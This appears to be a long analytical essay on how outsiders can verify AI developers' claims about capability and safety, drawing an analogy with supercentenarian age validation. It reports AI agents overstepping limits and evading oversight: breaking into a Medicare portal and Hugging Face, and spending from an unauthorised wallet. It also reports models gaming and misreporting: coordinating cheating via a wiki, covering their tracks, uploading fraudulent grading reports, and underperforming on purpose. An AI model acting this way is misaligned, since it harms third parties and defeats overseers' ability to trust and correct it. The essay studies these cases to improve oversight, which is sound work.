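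OpenAI asked Ryan Williams of MIT to lead the checking of its proof, and he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi. 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, reports that Impagliazzo found the first version "completely unreadable", and that the group prepared a clearer one before publication. OpenAI neither paid them nor asked them to sign a confidentiality agreement. This makes them credible judges of whether the proof works, but they did not observe the model finding it.

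An assessor checking the claim of no human help would need every prompt, every failed attempt and some account of who chose the problem, all of which the developer holds. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, worries that researchers will word disclosures of AI use in academic papers carefully, and perhaps misleadingly, once departments use those disclosures to judge them. A company selling the AI has reason to play up its part, unlike a researcher, who has reason to play it down.

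One proof also doesn't show how often the AI succeeds. OpenAI disclosed its low success rate in October, and Fortnow (2026) mentioned it in *Open No More* alongside his astonishment at the results, but companies don't always disclose a rate. OpenAI described its earlier examples of GPT-5 helping scientists as "curated illustrations" and not a systematic sample, which was candid but gave readers no success rate.

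### Is it the same model?

Linkage, which in age validation connects a birth record to a living person, connects an AI model's test result to the product people can use. The model's name is poor evidence of this connection, because developers often give several versions the same name, and a single version can behave very differently depending on its settings and computing budget.

OpenAI's o3 is the best-known case. In December 2024 the company announced that o3 had scored over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems assembled by Epoch AI, a research non-profit. No earlier model had scored above 2%. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI ran its own test and got about 10%.

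Epoch AI used 290 problems and thought that OpenAI might have used an earlier set of 180. If both sets were random samples of equally hard problems, the gap between the two scores would be about four times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might also have given the model more computing time or better supporting software. OpenAI had said in December that its higher score came from aggressive computing settings, and its chart included a lower score close to Epoch AI's.

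The released model was also different. ARC Prize, a non-profit that tests models on puzzles made of coloured grids, had measured the December version at 75.7%, and at 87.5% with far more computing power. It measured the April version at 41% on the low setting and 53% on medium, and reported that OpenAI had confirmed they were different models. The December scores were probably accurate for the system OpenAI tested that month, but customers never got that system.

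Another problem with FrontierMath became public between the announcement and the release. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions, and many of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known this. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and nobody has shown that it did. Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have been more open, and set aside 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. Later models have scored well above 25%, so the dispute now matters only for judging how far to trust an announcement.

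Meta's Llama 4 was a plainer case of mistaken identity. On the website LMArena, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings. In April 2025 Meta announced that Llama 4 Maverick had a rating of 1417, which put it second. The small print described the rated model as an "experimental chat version". Meta had tuned it for conversation, and it was different from the model whose weights Meta released under the Maverick name. The released version came 32nd when LMArena tested it.

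LMArena said that Meta should have made the difference clearer, published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, and changed its rules. Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had privately tried 27 versions on the site before the release. Choosing the top-rated of many versions gives a developer an advantage even if it cheats in no other way. If 27 equally good versions each had a rating with a standard error of 10 points (an invented figure), the top-rated one would look about 20 points better than it was. New votes on the chosen version would remove this advantage, but they would not show whether that version was the one on sale.

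Like Shigechiyo Izumi's birth record, the votes were genuine but concerned the wrong subject, so recounting them would not have found the error.

Even when the version is right, its settings can change the result. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions that most people find easy, and varied how much reasoning each model did before answering. On the strictest measure, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 35.3% at low effort and 67.6% at maximum effort. The researchers had to leave out Gemini 3.5 Flash because Google had retired it and was sending requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so anyone who asked for the old model by name would have tested the new one.

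A useful capability claim needs to include the exact model version, the date, the effort setting, the tools, the number of attempts and the cost. If the weights are published, an assessor can also compare the hash of the tested file with the hash of the released one. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the assessor can ask it the same questions before and after release. Clearly different answers would suggest a different model or different settings, though similar answers would not prove that the model was the same.

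### Who verifies scores now

Three organisations publish scores that they have measured themselves, and they differ most in who holds the questions and where the money comes from.

| | ARC Prize | Epoch AI | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the test | Its own staff | Its own staff | Its own staff |
| Who holds the questions | ARC Prize, though developers' servers receive some of them during tests | Epoch AI; OpenAI also has most of the original FrontierMath problems | Mostly public sets, with some private ones of its own |
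| Who pays | Donors | Mostly grants, with some commissioned work, including FrontierMath | Subscribers and business clients, including AI companies |
| What it publishes | Scores, cost per task and testing code | Scores and settings, with full transcripts for some public tests | Scores, methods and the cost of running the tests |

ARC Prize accurately calls one of its question sets "semi-private". To test a model that runs on a developer's servers, ARC Prize has to send the questions there and rely on the developer not to keep them. It reserves another set for competitions in which entrants submit their software to be run offline. This protects the questions much better, but developers of the leading closed models are unlikely to hand over their weights.

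Artificial Analysis has a partial answer to the linkage problem. Its founders have described testing models through accounts that do not carry the company's name, so that a developer can't easily serve the company a special version. This works only for models already on sale. When a developer gives any of these organisations early access, the organisation again relies on the developer to provide the version it will release.

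The funding is less worrying when the questions are public, because anyone who distrusts the result can repeat the test. Readers have to take more on trust when the questions are private. Google's researchers wrote *Humanity's First Exam* and keep 432 of its 544 questions private, while Google's models compete on it. It is somewhat reassuring that an OpenAI model came first.

Private benchmark questions can also be faulty, and outsiders have no way to see this. Kelly and colleagues audited 251 groups of questions that had already passed a test on people, and reported throwing out 115 for ambiguous wording, wrong answers or similar faults. A private benchmark whose owner had skipped such an audit would look much the same to outsiders.

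Comparisons with people also need checking. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the human baseline for the original ARC test's private tasks came from only two people, who scored 97% and 98%. In *Humanity's First Exam*, individual people got 90.8% of the final set's original questions right, while the best model got 97.8% of all the set's questions right on a single try. Someone could accurately say from these figures either that the model beats people at simple tasks or that it still fails some questions that nearly everyone gets right.

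### What distorts a test

Leaked questions are the most familiar problem. If a benchmark's questions and answers appear online, they may end up in a model's training data, and the model can then reproduce answers it couldn't work out. It helps to keep the questions private or to use unsolved problems, which have no known answers to leak, as Adamczewski and Bloom did with their 68 Erdős problems.

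Differences between repeated runs are easier to measure, though many announcements omit them. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. Kelly and colleagues asked each question six times. They also wrote the questions in groups of four slight variations and estimated the chance that a model would get all four right four times each.

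Requiring four correct runs is a much harsher test than scoring single tries. If a model answers a question correctly five times out of six, its single-try score is 83%. Only five of the 15 ways to choose four of those six runs avoid the wrong answer, so its score for four correct runs is 33%. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries but 29.4 points behind on the harsher measure. Neither score suits every use, because a mathematician who can check each answer needs only one success, while a company that wants to process invoices without supervision needs nearly every invoice to be right.

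Repeated runs also show when a lead could be due to chance. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 97.8% and 97.3% on single tries, each with a margin of error of 1.5 points, so the scores don't establish which is better.

Weak prompting makes a model look less able than it is. OpenAI reported that two settings had improved GPT-5.6's score on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's later test. One let the model keep its earlier reasoning and the other let it condense a long history. An assessor who didn't know about them would have understated the model's ability in good faith. Safeguards can have a similar effect. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer harmless questions on 1.6% of runs in *Humanity's First Exam*, and these refusals lowered its score by 4.4 points on the harsher measure.

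Assessors can see when a model refuses a task, but it is much harder to notice when it does worse work without saying so. They could look for this by giving the model closely matched tasks under two descriptions, such as safety research and ordinary programming, and running them often enough to compare the results.

The comparison would not detect a model that held back equally under both descriptions. This would be a serious gap in tests of dangerous abilities, because a model that holds back on weapons questions might do so however the assessor described the test.

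In the METR post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Once the best models pass nearly all of a test, even a flawless one gives only a minimum estimate of their ability.

### Why absence is harder to show

Almost all of these problems, except leaked questions and lucky runs, make a model look weaker than it is. A success is therefore strong evidence of an ability if the assessor wrote a new question and repeated the test, while a failure has many possible explanations.

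If a model fails a task in all 300 independent attempts, an assessor can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 1%. The true rate could still be 0.5%, in which case someone who made 1,000 attempts would have a better than 99% chance of at least one success. This matters only if they could recognise the success among the 995 or so failures. Someone fixing a faulty computer program could test each attempt by running it, but a novice with a thousand recipes for a pathogen might have no idea which one worked.

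The 1% limit also applies only to the prompts and tools that the assessor used, and a user may find better ones a month later. If the developer has published the weights, a user can also train the model further, producing a version that the assessor never tested. Assessors cannot ethically test some abilities directly. They don't ask novices to make a biological weapon, for example, so they use written questions or harmless laboratory tasks and have to judge how well these represent the real task.

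An assessor can make a finding that a model lacks a capability more convincing by trying harder to make the model succeed. The assessor can test a version without safeguards, pay experts to find better prompts, or train the model on worked examples of the task. Every method except better prompting requires more access than a stranger has.

Researchers can also measure how well an assessor finds hidden abilities. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. A few high-quality examples of the task were often enough. If assessors can recover most abilities that somebody has deliberately hidden, their failure to find one in a new model is stronger evidence that the model lacks it. Planting false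 files among accepted age claims tests validators in the same way. But a model that learned to hold back during ordinary training may not behave like one that researchers locked on purpose.

A developer should not claim that its model "cannot" do something. It could instead say that named assessors, with a stated budget and specified tools, failed to make a specified version do it in a given number of attempts. Others can check that statement and can tell from it when the evidence is out of date.

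### Productivity inside the company

Claims about productivity rank lowest because they depend on how a company's staff, models and computers work together, which leaves no separate system to test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) is a detailed example. Its main figures, as reported by The Rundown AI, are for the share of delegated tasks that agents finished without help. Between March and October, that share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

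The mix of tasks also changed over those months. Some of the rise may come from researchers learning what to delegate, and the effect could be large. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives October success rates of 79% for checking training runs and 25% for complex coding of the software that serves models to users. If agents did only these two kinds of work, always at these rates, and checking grew from a tenth of the tasks to two-fifths, overall success would rise from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the models. OpenAI's models surely did improve, but an outsider can't separate the two effects without the list of tasks.

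Other figures in the report measure activity. In October, the agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. Popular AI (2026) had already objected to an earlier version of this statistic in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, because running time doesn't measure discoveries or successful experiments. An agent that spends all night on a useless experiment raises the figure as much as one that spends all night and finds something.

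OpenAI also surveyed 101 people, and the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. But people can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced software developers and 246 tasks. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, and afterwards thought it had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved so much since then that the 19% is of little use now, but the mismatch between the developers' estimates and their measured times is still a good reason not to rely on surveys.

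Different companies' figures aren't comparable. In Anthropic's index, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading meant completing most of a task from a broad prompt under supervision, and Claude supplied some of the ratings itself. OpenAI counted unaided success on tasks its staff had chosen to hand over, so the figures don't show which company is ahead.

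An outside assessor with internal data can do better, as METR's work at Anthropic suggests. A randomised trial inside the company would be better still. Researchers would list their tasks in advance, an outsider would randomly choose the tasks for which they could use the newest agents, and someone who did not know which tasks those were would judge the results. The company would lose some working time and would probably not want to publish the task list, but it could still let the outsider publish the result.

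## Showing that AI safety incidents did not happen

The GRG's demand for proof of survival is meant to catch cases like that of Sogen Kato, whom Japanese officials had listed as 111 years old although he was dead. Medical Xpress (2010) reported that officials had not contacted him in person for decades, and UPI (2010) reported that he had been paid about $109,000 in benefits in the six years since his wife's death.

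When a family does not report a death, the dead person's recorded age keeps rising without any further deception. Similarly, when an AI incident goes unreported, the developer's safety record looks better with every month of apparently trouble-free use.

The harm done by missing reports depends on who relies on the list. According to *The mystery of Japan's missing centenarians explained*, the 234,354 missing people whom Newman cites amounted to 0.5% of the births recorded between 1872 and 1910, and their effect on life expectancy statistics was "effectively nil". Demographers mostly don't use the family registers to count the living, and a separate system records where people live. By contrast, 300 of the 500 supposed centenarians on the Greek list that Young and colleagues describe were dead, so anyone who relied on that list would have been wrong about most of them.

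It is easier to verify that a person is alive than that a model has caused no harm. One visit to Kato's bedroom would have been enough, but no single inspection can rule out harm somewhere in a billion conversations. Because everyone dies eventually, an entry for a living 140-year-old is also plainly wrong. CBS News reported that Japan's ministry told local offices to mark people listed as over 120 as unaccounted for. However long a clean safety record gets, its length alone never shows that it is false.

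### What a safety record claim has to state

Suppose a developer announces that its models have caused no serious incidents. Nobody can check this without knowing what counts as an incident, how much use and what period the record covers, and how likely someone was to notice and report an incident.

Definitions of an incident vary. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor that separates incidents, which have caused harm, from hazards, which plausibly could. The monitor lists *OpenAI and Apollo Research Warn of Deceptive Behaviors in Advanced AI Models* (2025) as a hazard because nobody had reported actual harm. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, covers cases of misalignment, whether or not they caused harm. Misalignment roughly means that a model did something its developer had not authorised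 and would not have wanted. If a criminal used an obedient model to commit fraud, the model would not be misaligned, so the case could be missing from OpenAI's list and still be an incident on the OECD's.

The incident rate also depends on what the developer counts as one incident. One of the six reports that OpenAI published with the framework concerned an unreleased model that wrote instructions into its own working notes, including directions to ignore the developer's messages. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, mention that OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. These could count as one incident or as 27, and a developer that wants a low rate will prefer the lower count. Either choice is defensible if the developer states it and counts uses on the same basis.

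The amount of use should include use inside the company. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks using tools such as a web browser) broke into an Australian government website. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. A safety record based only on customers' use would have left out the break-in.

Defining the period also requires two dates for each incident, the date it happened and the date somebody discovered it. Even careful readers of OpenAI's list disagree about when incidents happened. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) dates the earliest incident to January, but a month earlier Fried and Sabin had described one from the previous October.

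### How much a clean record proves

Let *p* be the probability that a single use of a model causes an incident, and suppose that uses are independent. The chance of no incidents in *n* uses is then

(1 − *p*)^*n*

The 95% upper bound on the incident rate *p* is the rate at which the chance of no incidents in *n* uses falls to 5%. Any higher rate would make a clean record even less likely. For large *n*, the bound is −ln(0.05) ÷ *n*, or about 3/*n*, so a million uses without an incident give an upper bound of about 3 per million. The same rule gives an upper bound of 1% on the success rate of a model that fails a dangerous task 300 times in a row.

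This assumes that the developer would have noticed every incident. If it detects and records only a share *d* of them, recorded incidents occur at a rate of *d* × *p*. The bound of 3/*n* applies to that product, so the bound on the true rate is

*p* ≤ 3/(*dn*)

With 10% detection, the same clean record over a million uses gives an upper bound of 30 incidents per million uses. If customers then use the model a billion times, that is consistent with up to 30,000 incidents, compared with 3,000 under full detection. If nobody knows the detection rate *d*, the clean record gives no useful bound.

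A developer that reports one incident can have a better safety record than one that reports none. With one recorded incident, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, so a developer with full detection and one incident in a million uses has a bound of 4.7 per million. A developer that recorded no incidents over the same number of uses, but would have caught only a tenth of any that occurred, has a bound of 30 per million.

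Assuming that uses are independent favours the developer. Agents that work together can copy each other's misbehaviour, so a million uses may contain far fewer than a million separate chances for something to go wrong. If those uses came in 1,000 batches and every agent in a batch tended to behave alike, the evidence would be closer to 1,000 independent trials, and the bound would be about 3 per thousand batches. Uses of last year's model also provide little evidence about this year's model.

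Monitors are probably worst at detecting the incidents that matter most. Fried and Sabin describe models that left instructions for their future selves to cover their tracks after cheating. According to Forlini, in the most recent incident on OpenAI's list, from 6 October, a model that the company used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it found. A monitor that catches 90% of clumsy mistakes might catch very few incidents like these, so using a single value of *d* for all incidents can be badly misleading.

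A developer could estimate *d* by staging incidents. Suppose an outside assessor secretly inserted 100 staged incidents into the logs and the developer's monitors caught 10. The detection rate would be about 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 5% to 18%. A cautious reader would use 5%, which doubles the bound again to 60 per million. The detection rate for surprising incidents would probably be lower still, because the staged ones would resemble incidents that somebody had already thought of.

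### Who noticed first

By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 incidents. Forlini reports that most of them happened in May or June and that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. The four incidents added most recently all happened in June, and OpenAI did not know about three of them until August or September. In one, on 26 June, a model paid for something from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, and OpenAI found out in September.

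If those four were typical, a safety record compiled at the end of July would have included at most a quarter of June's incidents, not counting any still undiscovered. Four cases that the company chose to publish are a poor sample, but they show that the most recent months of a record are the least reliable.

The Australian case has the best timeline, because a minister tabled almost 100 pages of messages about it in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates. Somebody at OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. On 19 June the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented this by 12 August, up to 54 days later, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed the responsible agency,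 Services Australia, on 10 September, 29 days after that. The agency saw the email the next afternoon.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct implications minor. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that he also thought the company had taken too long to disclose the breach. A company can have good reason not to publicize a hole in a website before it is fixed, since doing so helps other attackers, but that does not explain a delay in telling the website's owner privately.

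The other well-documented cases differ in who found them:

| Incident in 2026 | Who seems to have noticed first | How outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | Hugging Face reported it first | Hugging Face announced a breach, and OpenAI named its models as the cause the next week |
| Agents left messages for one another on a German wiki | OpenAI, though it is unclear how | Two outside researchers found the edits by searching the web |
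| An agent broke into the Medicare portal | OpenAI, in a later review | OpenAI emailed the agency 83 days after the breach |
| A model spent money from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet | OpenAI, in September | OpenAI added it to its list in October |
| GPT-5.6 deleted users' files and databases | The users | Software developers complained |

The dates in the first row come from PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026), and the last row from OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). Victims noticed damage to things they were watching. Services Australia evidently wasn't watching closely enough, because it learned about its breach from the company that caused it. So a developer can't assume it would have heard if its models had harmed anyone.

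The German case is the most awkward for OpenAI. The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* describes more than 15,000 edits, dating from May, in which agents shared ways to cheat on tasks and get around restrictions. Sydney Von Arx of the non-profit Nightingale and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd came across the activity in late August. They inferred that the agents were OpenAI's from account names and traffic through Microsoft's cloud, evidence that is suggestive but circumstantial. By then, OpenAI's officials had known about the activity for weeks and had not made it public.

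The evidence doesn't support The Next Web's further conclusion that automated detection has not found a single breakout at OpenAI or Anthropic. Nobody has explained how OpenAI learned about the wiki, and the review that found the Medicare breach must have been largely automated, because people could not have read billions of runs by hand. A fairer criticism is that the detection came late. After these incidents, OpenAI said it had extended its monitoring to all training and evaluation traffic of the relevant kinds, which implies that it had not monitored some of that traffic before.

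A growing list of incidents may reflect more searching. Anthropic audited 141,006 evaluation runs after OpenAI's first incident became public, and disclosed breakouts of its own. If the audit had found no breakouts, and would have caught any that occurred, the upper bound on the breakout rate would have been about 21 per million runs. But if Anthropic had never done the audit, its public record would have seemed cleaner than it does now.

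Under OpenAI's new reporting process, any employee can flag a case, and safety teams then place it on one of three tracks. Fried and Sabin report targets of six business days for cases that are ready to publish and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. The slowest track has no fixed target and is generally for complex cases involving third parties, such as the Medicare breach. An employee who is overruled can appeal to senior leadership. The process is voluntary, and everyone who decides what to publish works for OpenAI.

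### Driverless cars leave records elsewhere

Waymo's safety record is much easier to check, because police and insurers can record a crash without Waymo's permission. If a company leaves a crash out of its required reports to federal regulators, police or insurance records could therefore contradict those reports.

The 2025 journal article that found an 85% reduction in crashes with suspected serious injuries took Waymo's crashes from those federal reports. It covered driving without a human at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. It compared Waymo's crash rate with police-reported crashes per mile among human drivers on similar roads in the same areas. Waymo had two crashes with suspected serious injuries, where human drivers would have had about 13 over the same distance. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere between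 about 45% and 98%. By the end of September 2025, Waymo's public comparison covered 127 million miles and showed a 91% reduction, which makes chance a much less likely explanation.

Waymo employed all of the article's authors and supplied the mileage, and critics have questioned the comparison with human drivers. The human average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars without modern safety features, so beating it does not show that Waymo is safer than a sober driver in a new car. The researchers also had to estimate how many minor human crashes go unreported. This is the same problem as estimating *d*, but here a low estimate of detection makes Waymo look better, because it raises the number of crashes attributed to humans. The problem matters less for serious injuries, which people nearly always report.

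The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo addressed some of these objections in a 2024 study of liability insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for injuries. From a baseline of more than 500,000 claims, the researchers calculated that human drivers would have had 78 and 26 over the same distance. Waymo's advantage was nearly as large when compared only with human drivers of recent car models. Injured people start these claims, so Waymo could not keep the number down by failing to notice crashes. But both injury claims were still open, more claims could have arrived later, and Waymo staff helped write the study.

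Assessing death rates takes far more driving. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated in 2016 that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no deadlier than human drivers, whose rate was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This matches the 3/*n* rule, since 3 divided by 275 million is 1.09 per 100 million.

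Outside records can even reveal near misses. In late 2025, Austin's school district reported that Waymo's cars had illegally passed its stopped school buses 19 times that school year. Nobody was hurt, so there were no injury claims, but cameras on the buses recorded the violations. Waymo recalled its software that December.

A company can still hide the details of a publicly known crash. In October 2023, a car belonging to Cruise, then a competitor of Waymo's, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its report to federal regulators. It later admitted to filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

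Few harms from language models leave records this good. If a chatbot gives someone dangerous medical advice, the hospital may treat the patient without learning that a chatbot was involved.

### What incident databases check

Public databases collect some of these cases, but they check them much less thoroughly than the GRG checks age claims. The AI Incident Database, a non-profit project that went online in 2020, accepts links to published reports from anyone. Its editors decide whether a report describes harm or near harm implicating an AI system, and they group reports about the same event as one incident. They generally rely on the published reports and do not investigate the event themselves.

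The OECD's monitor automates more of the work. It gathers news articles and adds AI-generated summaries, with a short explanation of why each event is an incident or a hazard. The explanation for the deleted files begins with the fact that the article "explicitly states" that GPT-5.6 deleted them without consent. This checks what the article says, so the result would be the same if the article were wrong. The OECD warns readers not to report the monitor's contents as the OECD's official views.

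An entry in either database is closer to an application, in the GRG's terms, than to a validation. The databases are useful for finding cases to investigate, but they can't support a claim of safety because they depend heavily on what journalists cover and don't record how much people used each system. They would also miss any incident that only the developer knew about.

### What the law makes developers report

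Requiring developers to report safety incidents could fill part of this gap. California and the European Union already require this of developers of the most powerful models, and New York's requirement is due to start in January 2027.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | RAISE Act | AI Act |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
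| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The state government | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Position in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Signed in December 2025, not yet in force | Duty in force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |

The definitions are narrow. California's law covers deaths and injuries that result from stolen model weights or loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which generally means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and materially increases catastrophic risk. The Medicare breach, which injured nobody, probably would not qualify, and neither would most of the 19 incidents on OpenAI's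 list. A developer could therefore honestly report nothing to California in a year when its agents had broken into several websites.

All three deadlines also start when the developer discovers or identifies the incident. They would not have applied during the weeks between the Medicare breach and OpenAI's discovery of it, and they give developers an incentive not to look for incidents. To correct for this, a regulator must also check how well developers monitor their systems, which depends on laws requiring developers to admit outside assessors.

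The public also will not see most of what developers report. California exempts the reports from its public records law and will publish anonymised summaries once a year, starting in 2027. This protects security details and may make companies more willing to report, but customers will not be able to use the summaries to check a particular developer's safety record.

Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that, under planned stricter rules, a new Australian regulator would be able to penalise companies that do not "rapidly" notify the government of cybersecurity incidents. Whether a notification counts as rapid will depend largely on the date from which the delay is measured. OpenAI's notification came nearly three months after the Medicare breach and about a month after the date by which the company had documented it.

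## Access to records that the developer holds

Age researchers can usually check a family's papers against records in an independent archive. No similar archive exists for checking an AI developer's risk report, because the developer itself keeps the training logs, internal test results and staff reports.

### Four powers over a record

A developer decides which records exist, because it chooses what to measure and log. It also chooses which records to tell an outside assessor about, and it can withhold a record the assessor asks for or alter one after making it. A person claiming to be 110 has some of these powers, but in a weaker form.

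| Power | Longevity claimant | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Create | None over the birth record, though later papers may repeat what the claimant told an official | Chooses which tests to run, what to log and how to word staff surveys |
| Select | Can send only the helpful papers, but a researcher can search the archives for others | Can show only the helpful results, and often nobody else has the rest |
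| Withhold | Can refuse to share letters, photographs or DNA | Can refuse any request that no law or contract covers |
| Alter | Can change the family's copy, but not the registry's original | Can change the only copy |

Depositing hashes of records with a third party limits a developer's ability to alter them, but not its ability to withhold them or select which ones to share. Withholding is easier to notice than selection, because when a developer refuses a request, the assessor knows there is something to ask about.

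A developer's selection of records also limits how strongly even an excellent assessor's endorsement can support a claim. Suppose that, if the claim were false, the selected records would still lead a competent assessor to endorse it with probability *s*. The assessor then endorses a false claim with probability at least *s* and a true one with probability at most 1, so an endorsement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by at most 1/*s*.

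If *s* is 10%, the limit is 10 to 1, however clever the assessor is. The pathogen assurance in the earlier example needed evidence of 1,000 to 1, so *s* could be no more than 0.1%. The only ways to reach 1,000 to 1 are to give the assessor access that makes selection harder or to find evidence that the developer never handled.

### METR inside Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 is a good test of how far access can go. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked there from 12 August to 29 October. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens (the units in which developers measure model use), which METR used mostly to analyse data.

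*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR calling the access unprecedented. The access covered measurements from different stages of training, the computing power spent on each area, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. Brinsa adds that METR learned when each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff, so it could place models the public never saw on the same timeline as released ones.

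Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. METR could read the models' scores but not rerun the tests, so only Anthropic could create those records.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

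Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but called the guess substantially uncertain. It did not find that AI could yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without people.

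Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and METR states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential material that might help its competitors move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, some intermediate measurements, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely. It could also disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, and it used this right to publish a table of what it could and could not discuss.

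The reason for the redactions is plausible, since a method that speeds up AI research would be useful to rivals, and people who worry about the pace of AI also have grounds to want it kept secret. But the same reason could apply to almost anything of commercial value, and readers can't tell whether a particular redaction was necessary. METR saw the material and could object, but it acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions, so its failure to object to any one redaction is weak evidence that the redaction was justified.

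### What a reader can still check

Readers can check only part of the estimate of 1.9. Anyone can plot the scores of the models that Anthropic has released, but readers have to take the internal models' scores on trust. Mowshowitz thinks that someone who plotted the released models could argue that there was one jump, at the Mythos model, and otherwise no change of pace. Adding the recent internal models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and makes that argument much harder to defend.

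The 80% figure can't be checked. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) points out that METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit are redacted. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project and did not see the unredacted version. METR warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second team with the same files could have reached a different figure.

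This matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold near this level. As Cotra summarises it, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thought METR's report showed that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, but the company had stated in a securities filing earlier that week that it "may imminently meet" it. The published interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values above and below two, so readers can't tell from the evidence in METR's report whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

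The benefit of access was easier to see with Anthropic's August risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Brinsa reports that METR, working from the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public version's figure of less than two. Nobody without access to the private version could have made that correction, which came about three months late.

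METR had caught a smaller error in the February report, where Anthropic had counted one missing answer to a staff survey as a "no". METR found the report's evidence inadequate to show that the risk was very low, but accepted that conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. An age validator would likewise accept a true claim that had poor papers but a good independent record.

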